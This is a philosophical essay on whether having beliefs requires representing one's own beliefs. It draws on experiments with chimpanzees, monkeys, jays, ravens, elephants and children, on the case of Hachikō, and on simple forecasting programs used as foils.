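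Marcus (2025), in *"Belief" and Belief*, asks which states a theory of belief has to cover. People use the word "belief" for the conscious state that is part of a person's knowledge and, fancifully, for the states of alarm clocks. Marcus argues that a theory of our kind of belief need not describe anything we share with creatures that aren't rational. He takes this to support the view that rationality transforms an animal mind into a different kind of mind rather than merely adding abilities to it.

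Marcus has a point, because we would learn little about people from a theory that had to fit alarm clocks. But like his defence of the accompaniment claim, this argument applies only to the beliefs of rational beings, so it leaves open whether the dog has beliefs of another kind.

The idea of a transformed mind also makes it harder to understand how children become reflective. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Nonverbal Rationality?* that reflection might grow out of simpler responses. For example, a new colleague promises to come to a meeting and doesn't, then promises to send a document and doesn't. After each failure you correct one expectation. Eventually you conclude that the colleague is unreliable, and you are undecided about whether to believe the next promise. If children learn to assess evidence in this way, they must respond to evidence before they can assess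 it.

Hilary Kornblith attacks the requirement more directly in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) and *On Reflection* (2012). He thinks animals have beliefs, and that their beliefs and perceptions can correct one another without any belief about beliefs. He also argues that requiring reflection leads to a regress. Suppose the passenger can't rationally give up her belief until she thinks "I believe that the train has arrived, and the empty track is a reason to stop believing it". She still has to respond to that thought by giving up the belief. If responding rationally requires a further thought about that thought, she will never finish. If it doesn't, she can respond rationally to at least one thought without reflecting on it, and defenders of the requirement have to explain why she couldn't have responded to the empty track in the same way.

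Defenders usually reply that the passenger needs only the ability to reflect, so no series of thoughts has to take place. This stops the regress but makes the role of reflection unclear. If she drops her belief when she sees the track, without using that ability, it isn't clear why her revision would have been less rational if she had lacked it. Adults often revise beliefs without reflecting, as *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* acknowledges, although they can assess their reasons when they stop to do so.

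Other accounts also distinguish revising for a reason from merely changing. Hofmann cites Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan, who hold that someone believes something for a reason if her competence to revise the belief, should the reason cease to be a good one, sustains it. This competence is a kind of know-how, and the dog would have some of it if it expected its owner when it heard the bell but stopped relying on the bell once trains no longer followed. Melis (2026) similarly argues in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* that one can take premises to support a conclusion without reflecting on them.

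José Luis Bermúdez agrees with much of what Davidson says about language. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), he argues that thinking about thoughts requires language, because a thinker needs sentences to examine a thought. But he holds that creatures without language can still think about the world. They can change their beliefs when the evidence changes, though they can't consider how well the evidence supports those beliefs. On this view, the dog and the passenger can both stop expecting the train, but only the passenger can ask whether one missed train is enough evidence that the service has ended, because that requires reflecting on her reasons.

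One could instead reserve the word "belief" for the results of reflection. Jarvie (2004), in *Acceptance, Belief and Cognition*, argues that ordinary thinking relies on acceptance, an attitude that doesn't mark anything as true or plausible, and that we evaluate what we accept only when we have recognised a conflict and have to decide something. On this view, the dog would have acceptance and few beliefs, if any. But until something went wrong, the passenger would also lack most of what we ordinarily call her beliefs, including her belief that the train was coming at 17:05.

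### How sure a system is

Perhaps a system represents its own beliefs in a simpler way, by keeping track of how reliable they are. Suppose two programs both give tonight's train a 0.9 probability of being on time. One has records of 10 trains, 9 of them on time, and the other has records of 100 trains, 90 of them on time. Tonight's train is late. The first program now has 9 out of 11 on time and gives the next train about 0.82. The second has 90 out of 101 and gives about 0.89. If the next nine trains were late too, the programs would give 0.45 and about 0.82.

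Each program in effect corrects its estimate by 1/(*n* + 1) of the prediction error, where *n* is the number of trains it had already recorded. With an error of −0.9, the first program's estimate falls by about 0.08 and the second's by about 0.009. A program that stored only the 0.9 couldn't adjust the size of its corrections this way, because that number doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

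*n* could be a record of trains, or it could represent how far to trust the estimate, which would make it a belief about a belief. Theories of content that look at how a system uses its states give some support to the second reading. The program uses *n* to set how much it changes its estimate, and this works well only if estimates with a high *n* are in fact more reliable. If a clerk enters the same ten trains ten times, the program will correct its estimate too slowly. We could say that it has the wrong number of trains or that it overrates its own estimate, and nothing in the program gives us reason to prefer either description.

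Even on the second reading, *n* doesn't represent the estimate as a belief. It controls how quickly a stored number changes, just as a similar count could control how quickly a thermostat adjusts its target. If the passenger thinks "I've only taken this line twice, so I shouldn't be so sure", she is thinking about her own opinion and why it might be false. The program can be similarly cautious just because it has few records.

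### Declining a hard test

Robert Hampton (2001) looked for something like this in two rhesus monkeys. He showed each monkey a picture on a screen. After a delay, the monkey could take a memory test or decline it, though on some trials it had to take the test. Picking the right picture earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less appealing food pellet. Both monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on compulsory ones, and they declined more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they weren't simply reacting to how hard the options looked.

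In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees reconsider a choice. A chimpanzee picked one of two cups, either of which might hold food, and the experimenters then offered it a smaller but certain reward instead. Chimpanzees were more likely to take the certain reward if they hadn't seen which cup the food went into. The number of hiding places also affected their choices when they couldn't see the hiding at all. When the experimenters showed them what was in the other cup, they changed or kept their choice accordingly.

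The study's title attributes to them the thought that their guesses could be wrong, but the thought that the food might be in either cup would be enough to explain what they did. Peter Carruthers explains the whole class of experiments this way, arguing that how strongly an animal believes and wants things determines what it does. Suppose a monkey gets four pieces of food for a correct answer, none for a wrong one, and three for declining. If it gives the picture on the left a 0.9 probability of being correct, it can expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 pieces from answering, so it should answer. If it gives that picture only 0.6, it can expect 2.4 and should decline. The probability is about the picture, so the explanation doesn't require the monkey to think about its own memory.

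Joëlle Proust thinks this account is incomplete. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), she argues that animals and people monitor their own mental activity through cues that arise during it, such as how quickly or easily a memory comes. These cues produce a feeling of confidence or doubt, which leads them to continue or give up. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue feels that she knows it before she can say what it is. This case is awkward for Carruthers, because the person has no particular name in mind to which she could give a high probability. He could answer that she is predicting that a name will come to her, and that this prediction need not be about belief either.

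Proust calls this monitoring metacognition but denies that it requires the concept of belief. A monkey can decline the test because it feels doubt, without classifying anything as a memory that might be false. Carruthers and Proust therefore disagree about whether the animal monitors itself, but neither account supports the second-order requirement. Even if some animals do think "I might be wrong", these experiments don't show that they must think this to have beliefs about pictures and food.

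### The stone in the box

Declining a test is a response to poor evidence. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues studied what chimpanzees do when evidence they have already relied on turns out to be worthless. They published five experiments in *Science* in October 2025, with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

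In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one box and chose a box. It then got a clue that favoured the other box and chose again. Seeing the food was strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs was weaker, according to ScienceAlert. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on the research, gives results for 15 chimpanzees, which were more likely to switch when the weak evidence came first. In both experiments, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52). Across the five experiments, the chimpanzees made rational choices two or three times as often as irrational ones, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025).

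Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, didn't think these two experiments showed reflection. "You can revise your beliefs without really thinking about the evidence," he said in Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*. In the third experiment, the researchers presented strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for another and none for a third, then took the first box away. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence, so they had attended to more than the strongest evidence. In the fourth, they were more likely to change their minds after hearing a second piece of food drop into a box than after hearing the same rattle again.

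The fifth experiment bears most directly on the argument from revision. The conference abstract describes a version with 22 chimpanzees. Some had chosen a box because they had seen food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. Others had chosen a box because it rattled, and the experimenter took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. Chimpanzees switched more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001), and the effect was about the same for sight and sound.

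Philosophers call the stone a defeater, meaning evidence that takes away a reason for believing something. An overriding defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as an empty box. An undermining defeater shows only that the original evidence doesn't support the belief. Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó argue that an animal can respond to an undermining defeater only by assessing its evidence, which is a basic form of reflection. Schleihauf draws a similar conclusion from the fifth experiment. Engelmann described the chimpanzee's reasoning to 404 Media, beginning with "I used to believe food was in there".

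But a chimpanzee could reach the same result by thinking about stones and apples. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the first box contains a stone one time in four, whether or not the apple is there too. The first box rattles if it contains the apple or a stone. Hearing the rattle raises the probability that the apple is in that box from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8. Seeing the experimenter take out a stone undermines that evidence, and the probability falls back to 0.5, because a stone was just as likely to be there with the apple as without it. This calculation doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. To track these connections, a chimpanzee needs to remember the rattle and have some idea of what makes boxes rattle, but it doesn't need to think about what it used to believe.

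If a box never contains both an apple and a stone, finding the stone lowers the probability of an apple to zero, which makes the stone an overriding defeater. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, think Schleihauf's chimpanzees got evidence of this kind. The picture of the apple seems to support them, since it shows the chimpanzee that there was no apple where it had seemed to see one. It is less clear that the stone does. If the stone only undermined the evidence for the apple and nothing else favoured either box, a chimpanzee would have no more reason to switch than to stay. But we would still expect more switching after a stone than after a leaf, so we can't tell from the difference between the two conditions how the chimpanzees understood the stone. It would help to know whether they switched much more than half the time.

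Niederl and Virányi have a more general objection to earlier studies of undermining defeaters. In one study, dogs followed a person's pointing to the container with food. That person then sometimes pointed to the empty container. When the pointing became reliable again, the dogs were reluctant to follow it, although they tended to follow a new person's pointing. They may have judged the first person unreliable, or they may only have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. Niederl and Virányi argue that whenever an animal learns that a source is unreliable through repeated disappointments of the same kind, the disappointments themselves are a simpler explanation of its behavior.

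Blakey and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing the signal. They tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. One informant always indicated where the reward was, and another was right only half the time. Each informant indicated a place by crouching, lifting something or making a sound, and switched actions twice. A subject that had recognised the second informant as unreliable should have been warier of that person's new signals than of the reliable person's. Children, dogs and pigs followed both informants about equally often. All three groups became less willing to follow either informant as the trials went on, which might show doubt about informants in general or just uncertainty.

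These results don't show that two-year-olds can't assess evidence, since the task may have been too hard. Even if they can't, the children were looking for a reward behind one of two screens, and it would be strange to conclude that they had no beliefs about where it was. If the chimpanzees do reflect on their evidence, a defender of the second-order requirement could welcome the finding, because the chimpanzees might then meet the requirement without language. Davidson would have more trouble with this finding than McGinn or Shoemaker would. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American in *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that he thought the chimpanzees were reflecting in some way but was agnostic about what their thoughts contained.

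### Hachikō

A dog that does not revise its expectations is a harder case for those who think animals have beliefs. Hidesaburō Ueno, a professor at Tokyo Imperial University, acquired an Akita puppy, Hachikō, in January 1924. The dog used to meet him at Shibuya Station after work. Ueno died suddenly at work on 21 May 1925. Hachikō went to the station that evening as usual, and he kept returning for most of the next ten years, until shortly before his own death in March 1935. Hachikō lived with several households after Ueno's death, and the few records from 1925 to 1928 often contradict one another.

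If Ueno had come home on 300 evenings and Hachikō's expectation had worked like the programs that count trains, the probability he gave to Ueno's return would have fallen to 0.5 after 300 evenings without him and to about 0.08 after 3,500. A person would have given up much sooner, because she could consider that Ueno might never come back.

Hachikō may have stopped expecting Ueno but kept going to the station. Some vendors there fed him, and he may have gone out of habit. Alternatively, he may still have faintly expected Ueno and strongly wanted to see him. The home where he spent many of those years was about 20 minutes' walk from the station, and a dog that badly wants to see someone might make that walk for a small chance of seeing him. Neither explanation implies that he ignored the evidence.

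Hachikō may have expected Ueno just as strongly in 1934 as in 1925. If so, his expectation would no longer have been open to correction by Beisecker's standard, and the premise that believers must revise their beliefs would give us a reason not to call it a belief. But a widow may listen for her husband's key in the door for years, even though she knows that he is dead and can say that her expectation is irrational. She has the concept of belief, and she still expects him. So even if Hachikō failed to revise his expectation, that wouldn't show that he failed because he lacked the concept of belief.

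Hachikō responded to Ueno's absence in the first few days. He sniffed and paced around the house, then disappeared, and on 24 May a servant found him in an outdoor store that held the shirt Ueno had been wearing when he died. He seems to have expected to find Ueno in one place and, when he didn't, searched in another. Nobody tested what he expected at the station in later years, for instance by moving the vendors' food to another street and seeing whether he still went to the ticket gates.

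## Expecting what comes next and believing something about a later time

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein accepted that a dog can believe its master is at the door. He then asked whether it could also believe its master would come in two days' time, and added, "How am I supposed to answer this?" (quoted in Phillips, *Talking to the Animals*). Elsewhere in the *Investigations*, he pointed out that we say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid its master will beat it tomorrow.

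Part of the difficulty is that nothing a dog does on Monday seems to express an expectation about Wednesday rather than Tuesday. The passenger can say "Wednesday", write it in her diary or buy a ticket for that day. Suppose the dog's owner travels every other day, and the dog learns to come to the station only on those days. Something in the dog might build up over two days until it sent the dog to the station, much as hunger sends it to its bowl. The dog would then come on Wednesday without having thought about Wednesday on Monday. To be convinced that it had, we would want to see it do something on Monday that was useful only because of what would happen on Wednesday.

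The passenger has three abilities. She can get ready for the next event, as when she hears the train and picks up her bag. On Monday she can think about a later event, the arrival of Wednesday's train. She can also think of that arrival as one of several possibilities, so she packs a book in case the railway cancels the train. A creature could have some of these abilities without the others. A rat at a fork in a maze might consider both paths without thinking about tomorrow, and a child who knows that her grandmother comes on Sundays may never have considered that her grandmother might not come.

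### Expecting and judging

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told young children a story about a mouse who leaves his cheese by one of two mouse holes and goes to sleep. While he sleeps, someone moves the cheese to the other hole. When the mouse was about to come out to fetch the cheese, many children from about the age of three looked at the hole where he had left it. But when the experimenter asked where he would go, many of the same children chose the other hole.

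Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, explain early looking of this kind as an expectation of what will happen without a judgement that it will. They attribute it to unconscious knowledge of regularities in how people behave.

It would be odd to say that these children believed the mouse would come out of both holes, and we could avoid saying so by counting only their answers as beliefs. Adults' expectations sometimes conflict with their judgements too. When the passenger steps onto an escalator she can see has stopped, she may lurch because her body has prepared for it to move. She doesn't believe it is moving, so an expectation isn't always a belief.

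But the passenger's judgment conflicts with what her legs are prepared for, whereas nothing in the dog seems to conflict with its expectation. The dog waits, watches and searches because of that expectation. The escalator case is therefore no reason to deny that an expectation can be a belief when it controls everything the creature does.

Even if belief requires judgement, it may not require the concept of belief. The children who chose the wrong hole judged that the mouse would come out there because they didn't take his false belief into account. Perner has long argued that children of that age don't yet understand beliefs as representations. So on Perner's own view, children judge what will happen before they can think of a judgement as something that may be false.

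### A model of the present

Another reason to deny that the dog has beliefs about the future is that it may not represent the future at all. In *Thinking in and about time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2018) distinguish two systems for dealing with change. A temporal updating system keeps a model of how things are, including things out of sight, and changes the model as new information comes in, but it doesn't represent how things were or will be. A temporal reasoning system represents other times and the order of events. Hoerl and McCormack argue that animals have only the updating system, and that children start with only that system but adults use both.

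Suppose the passenger hears at four o'clock that staff moved her train to platform 1 at three. Half an hour later, someone tells her that staff had moved it to platform 2 at two. If she just updated her model with each piece of news, she would go to platform 2. To work out that the train is at platform 1, she has to order the moves by when they happened, not by when she heard about them.

An animal with an updating system can anticipate a good deal. It can learn that trains follow the bell, and so get ready for a train when the bell rings. It can also respond to how much time has passed. *Mental time travel in animals* (Latham, Miller and Pedersen, 2024) describes a proposal that rats do this with accumulators and fading memory traces. A rat could respond to how faded a trace was without representing when anything had happened, and the dog's two-day routine could work in a similar way.

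On Hoerl and McCormack's theory, the dog's expectation could still be wrong about a future event because of what the expectation is for, but the dog wouldn't represent the arrival as later than now. This would limit what the dog could have beliefs about, but it might still have some, since its model of the present might include its owner's absence and the food at home. The theory doesn't imply that the dog would need to think about that model to believe those things.

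Several commentators questioned the division into two systems. Hoerl and McCormack had supported it partly by pointing out that adults' ideas about time seem to contradict each other. Melnikoff and Bargh (2019) replied that contradictory beliefs are not good evidence for two systems, and that it is more plausible that a single system becomes able to represent time. Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani (2019) asked whether updating and reasoning use different representations and whether they are the only processes involved. Isham, Ziskin and Peterson (2019) wanted an account that described specific computations rather than "systems" and included the conscious experience of time.

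If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, there may be no sharp line between creatures that represent time and creatures that don't. *Time in mind*, a review published in January 2026, reaches a similar view from studies of food storing in birds and memory in rodents. It treats thinking about time as a set of abilities that come in degrees and vary from task to task.

What counts as representing a later time is also unclear. Latham and colleagues distinguish four ways of representing when something happens. A creature may represent how far off an event is, its order among other events, its place on a timeline, or simply whether it is past or future. A passenger waking from a nap may know that her stop comes after the tunnel without knowing how many minutes away it is. A bird needs to know how long ago it hid food to tell whether the food is still edible, but it doesn't need to know the date. Latham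 and colleagues think any of the four can be enough for thinking about the past or future. Requiring a timeline would make it much easier to conclude that only humans can do this.

They call several of these states "meta-representations" because the creature represents something again, this time along with when it happens. This isn't metarepresentation in the sense used here, because a bird that represents the worms as hidden five days ago is representing the worms again, not its memory of them.

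### Breakfast for a jay

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues reported the kind of experiment needed to address Wittgenstein's question, in which an animal could do something in the evening that would be useful only the next day. Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Each jay spent three mornings in a room where it got breakfast and three in a room where it got none. One evening the researchers gave the birds whole pine nuts and, for the first time, trays in both rooms to hide them in. The birds hid about three times as many nuts in the room where they had gotten no breakfast.

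The researchers tested each bird only once, so it couldn't have learned from experience that hiding nuts in that room was useful. But the room might have reminded the jays of being hungry, and hunger might make jays store food. In a second experiment, the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog food in the other. They tended to hide each food in the room where they hadn't been getting it, which is hard to explain by a general association with hunger.

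The jays may just have a habit of spreading each kind of food around. If a jay's model of its surroundings includes "peanuts here, none there", it could put peanuts in the second room without thinking about tomorrow morning. In that case, it would be using an updating system. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) cites other experiments in which birds of the crow family stored food according to what they would want later, even when they wanted something else at the time. The habit explanation is less convincing for those experiments.

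Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath trained five ravens to use a stone to open a box containing food, and to exchange a token for food. Later, with the box out of sight, they offered the ravens the stone among objects that could not open it. The ravens tended to pick the stone, keep it and use it when the box came back, in some tests after 17 hours. They also tended to choose it over a small piece of food they could eat straight away.

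Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf replied in 2017 that the ravens might have chosen the stone because they had learned to associate it with food. The next year, Johan Lind showed that a computer model of associative learning could produce similar choices. For example, suppose a raven gives the stone a value *v*, which starts at 0. Whenever the stone leads to food worth 10, *v* rises by a tenth of the difference between 10 and *v*. After 30 rewards, *v* is 10 × (1 − 0.9³⁰), or about 9.6. A raven that picks the object with the highest value will then take the stone over a useless object worth 0 or a scrap of food worth 3, whether or not it expects to see the box again.

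An experiment with New Caledonian crows by Markus Boeckle and colleagues is harder to explain this way. As Latham and colleagues describe it, a crow saw one of three kinds of apparatus with meat inside. The experimenters then moved the crow to another compartment, where five minutes later it had to choose between three tools and a piece of apple. Only one tool would work, and the crow couldn't use it until ten minutes after choosing. All the crows that had passed the training succeeded. Since the right tool depended on the apparatus, a crow couldn't succeed by always choosing the same valuable object. But it could have learned to associate each tool with an apparatus, or remembered the apparatus as something next door rather than as something it would meet in ten minutes.

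So it remains doubtful whether these birds represent later times. Even if they do, a jay that represents a room without food tomorrow morning is representing a room, a morning and a lack of food. It doesn't need to represent its own expectation to do this, or to store nuts for that morning.

### Train and no train

Redshaw (2014), in *Does metarepresentation make human mental time travel unique?*, argued that something would still be missing. He was responding to evidence that rats can mentally represent routes they have never taken and then tend to take them, which had led some researchers to suggest that human and animal foresight differ only in degree. His argument for a difference in kind has two premises:

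1. To think about the future as people do, one must treat an imagined event as one that may not happen.
2. To treat an imagined event in this way, one must represent one's imagining as a representation, which may not match what happens.

Redshaw drew this conclusion about human foresight and wasn't offering a theory of belief. But if every belief about the future had to be like human foresight, a creature would need metarepresentation to believe that a train would come.

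People seem to treat imagined events as ones that may not happen, but it is doubtful that this requires a thought about imagining. A passenger who thinks "the train may not come" is thinking about the train. She can easily go on to think "what I am imagining may be wrong," which is about what she imagines, but a system might be able to represent both outcomes, the train coming and not coming, without having that second thought.

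The forecasting program with the track sensor divides its probability between an on-time, a late and a cancelled train. Suppose the railway company also lets it decide whether to keep a bus ready. The bus costs £20, and stranded passengers cost £300 in compensation. If the probability of no train is 0.1, the expected cost without a bus is 0.1 × £300 = £30, which is more than the price of the bus, so the program orders it. The program has taken into account both the train running and the train being cancelled, and has treated them as mutually exclusive, because raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. It has done this by representing trains, buses and costs, without representing any of its own representations.

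Redshaw could ask what stops the program from treating "no train" as a fact and sending everyone home by bus at once. In a person, knowing that she is only imagining an empty track might prevent this mistake. But a chess program examines huge numbers of positions that could arise from its next few moves without treating any of them as the current position. It stores them separately and uses them only to compare moves. Perner suggested something similar about children in *Understanding the Representational Mind* (1991). A two-year-old can pretend that a banana is a telephone without getting confused about bananas, because she keeps her model of the pretend situation separate from her model of the real one. In Perner's view, she can do this before she understands that either is a model.

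A better argument for Redshaw's premise starts from the word "may". If the railway company has already cancelled the train, it no longer has any real chance of coming. If the passenger still says that it may come, she seems to mean that it may come as far as she knows. Perhaps thinking of an event as possible always means thinking about the limits of one's own knowledge.

I don't think this follows, because a thought can depend on a fact about the thinker without being about that fact. Whether the café is on the left depends on which way the passenger is facing, but she can turn left towards it without thinking about which way she is facing. Similarly, a possibility may be open for her because of what she doesn't know, even if she isn't thinking about her own ignorance. Some evidence from children also supports this. Elizabeth Robinson and colleagues reported in 2006 that young children were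 better at preparing for every possibility when chance had yet to decide the outcome than when it had decided but they couldn't see the result. If children learned to handle possibilities by thinking about their own ignorance, we might have expected them to do at least as well when the result was hidden.

Redshaw puts his claim more cautiously in *Remembered Futures and Anticipated Pasts* (2024). He leaves open whether being aware of an event as future depends on understanding that one's present mind can represent one's future mind. Such awareness would require metarepresentation only if it does. He also discusses recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, in which a rat's brain activity switches rapidly between two routes it might take. He suggests that this activity could help an animal choose between alternatives even if the animal didn't understand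 that they were mutually exclusive and wasn't conscious of them. So he allows that a brain can represent two alternatives without metarepresentation, although he wouldn't call this mental time travel.

### A tube with two exits

Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a simple test of whether children and apes prepare for two mutually exclusive outcomes. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of the two exits. Someone who puts a hand under one exit will catch it about half the time, while covering both exits guarantees a catch. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes*, a 2018 study, points out that the task needs no spoken instructions and that covering the second exit takes almost no effort. So if a child ignores that exit, it probably isn't because the outcome is too unlikely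 to bother with.

Hope and colleagues report that in the original 2016 study, four-year-olds covered both exits immediately and kept doing so. Two-year-olds and great apes covered only one. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that across their studies, five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without having seen it done. All five then went back to covering one, so although they could make the movement, they apparently hadn't understood why it worked.

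Hope and colleagues tried the task with 12 Asian elephants in Thailand and published the results in November 2025. An elephant could cover both exits by curling its trunk beneath them. Only Nammei, a 16-year-old, did so with any consistency, in 89 of her 299 solo trials. The other 11 elephants did so in 16 of their 1,978 solo trials, and some of those 16 may have been trunks bending across both openings by chance.

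The apes may have understood the possibilities but found it awkward to use both hands, though Redshaw and Suddendorf conclude that this can't be the whole explanation. Megan Lambert and Mathias Osvath tested it with two parallel tubes. Chimpanzees covered both exits in 24.4 per cent of trials when the experimenters dropped a reward down each tube, but in only 3.4 per cent when they dropped one reward down either tube. Three chimpanzees learned to cover both exits almost every time when there were two rewards, but did so in only 17 to 58 per cent of trials when there was one.

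Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2023) first taught chimpanzees how to hold a platform steady. Each chimpanzee then faced two platforms with food on them. A stone falling from a tube would tip the food off a platform unless the chimpanzee held that platform steady. In the test condition, a forked tube had an exit above each platform. In the control condition, a single tube led to only one platform, so there was no reason to hold the other.

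The 16 chimpanzees held both platforms in 72 per cent of test trials and 49 per cent of control trials. On the first trial, eight held both in the test condition and seven in the control condition. The overall difference suggests that they were sensitive to the second exit, but in about half of the control trials they also held a platform that was in no danger. Redshaw and Suddendorf also point out that there were two pieces of food to protect. A chimpanzee might have wanted both pieces and paid more attention to both when there was an exit above each, without thinking that the stone would fall on the left or the right but not both.

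Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Invited Reply*, accept that the second exit could have drawn attention to the second platform. But in one of their earlier experiments, chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first box, which we wouldn't expect if they simply wanted both boxes. Engelmann and colleagues also argue that the original tube task requires a subject to see the alternatives and to invent a way of dealing with them, and that apes may fail only at the second. Three-year-olds, who often fail the tube task, can choose a container that is certain to give them the toy they want over one that only might. Yet chimpanzees did badly on another of the team's tasks, in which one place was certain to contain a reward and another only might. The evidence on whether chimpanzees consider alternatives is therefore mixed.

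Clearer evidence that they do would still not show that they represent their own expectations. Redshaw and Suddendorf acknowledge that even children might cover both exits by matching one hand to each, or by thinking "maybe left" and "maybe right" without connecting the two. A more sophisticated child might think that the reward will come out on the left or the right but not both, which is still a thought about the reward rather than about the child's own expectations.

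Failing the task doesn't count against having beliefs about what will happen, either. An ape that holds its hand under the left exit may believe that the grape will come out there. It will be wrong about half the time and would do better to consider the other exit, but people also form definite beliefs about what will happen when they should have considered an alternative.

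## What else a prediction needs in order to be a belief

Even if belief doesn't require representing one's own beliefs, it seems wrong to say that a departure board believes the train will come at 17:05. A numerical weather model does much more than the board, but it doesn't seem to believe anything either.

A model of this kind divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It uses the laws of physics to calculate these values a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches, say, Thursday. Before each new forecast, the system corrects its stored values by combining its last forecast with new measurements. Suppose it forecast 12 °C for one box and a weather balloon measures 15 °C. If the error variance is 1 for the forecast and 2 for the measurement, the system moves its estimate 1/(1 + 2) of the way towards the measurement,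 to 13 °C. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in London on Thursday in 35 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at 70 per cent.

The system compares its predictions with what happens and corrects itself, so it has expectations in the sense used here. It is still a pure predictor, because it has no goals and takes no actions of its own. An airline may cancel flights because of the forecast, but nothing in the model depends on whether it does.

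### Acting on a prediction

How people act on a belief depends on what they want. Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* gives the example of Harry, who believes that the sun is shining. He goes to the beach if he wants a tan and stays at home if he is worried about skin cancer. So one candidate condition is that a belief guides action together with goals, and leads to different actions when the goals differ.

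Some ants fail this condition. They carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect oleic acid, which dead ants give off. Anyone who knows that an ant has detected the acid can predict what it will do without knowing what it wants. Ruth Millikan calls a state like the ant's a pushmi-pullyu representation, because it both registers a fact and directs a response.

Even when an animal learns, its representation can stay tied to a single action. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. The bird can learn that a particular person is harmless. But as Starzak and Newen point out, in this situation it always responds the same way to anything it still classes as a predator. It has learned when to perform the display, but its representation of a predator still leads to only one action.

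The forecasting program that can order a bus does better than the ant, because it can act differently on the same probability when the costs change. It gave a probability of 0.1 that there would be no train, and ordered a £20 bus because the expected compensation for stranded passengers was 0.1 × £300 = £30. If the company cuts the compensation to £100, the expected cost falls to £10, so the program doesn't order a bus.

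One multiplication and one comparison seem too little to turn the program's 0.1 into a belief. One possible reason is that the costs reflect the company's goals, not the program's. Another comes from Starzak and Newen, who think a state becomes more like a belief as it becomes less tied to any one action and can combine with more goals and more information. On their account, the program's probability is only slightly like a belief, because it affects a single decision about a bus. The dog's expectation is more like one, because it affects where the dog goes, what it watches and where it searches, and the same expectation might send the dog the other way if it feared someone on the train.

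### Open to many inferences

A belief can also combine with other beliefs. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) used this to distinguish beliefs from the states that help to produce them, which he called subdoxastic.

One of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a pattern of black and white dots. When the two patterns were identical, people saw a flat surface. When Julesz shifted part of one pattern sideways, they saw that part in front of the rest or behind it. Something in their visual systems must have registered the shift, but people could say only that some dots looked closer than others.

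That state led to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other things. A person who believes that the dots on one retina are shifted can infer almost anything from it, given suitable further beliefs. She can also acquire the belief in many ways, for instance by reading an instrument or asking a scientist. Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" for this reason. He made the same point about grammar. Suppose your brain stores a certain rule of English, and you believe that if English has this rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule helps you understand sentences but you can't use it as a premise in reasoning about him.

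Stich's second mark of belief is that people can normally become conscious of what they believe. Declan Smithies considers this mark the decisive one. In a blog post titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, like Stich's paper, he separates the two marks by changing the grammar example. If you would consciously judge that English has the rule but don't draw the conclusion about Chomsky, you seem irrational, which suggests that you believed English has the rule and failed to use your belief. If you draw the conclusion but wouldn't judge that English has the rule, Smithies thinks you ought not to have drawn it, so the stored rule wasn't a belief.

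His second case is less convincing, because the person might believe the rule without being able to bring it to mind. Even if he is right about people, his argument relies on their having both conscious judgments and a large body of beliefs with which to compare a stored rule. The weather model has no larger body of beliefs from which its states could be isolated. A change in the model's pressure over Iceland can affect its forecasts of wind in Scotland and rain in Denmark, but the model can't infer from the rain that people will carry umbrellas. Stich's contrast doesn't determine whether the model is a very small mind whose states are all well connected or a single process like the one that detects shifted dots.

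Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). His generality constraint says that someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of. If the passenger can think that the train is late and that the café is closed, she can also think that the train is closed and that the café is late, however odd those thoughts would be. Evans saw thinking about the train as a single ability, which she uses in all her thoughts about it.

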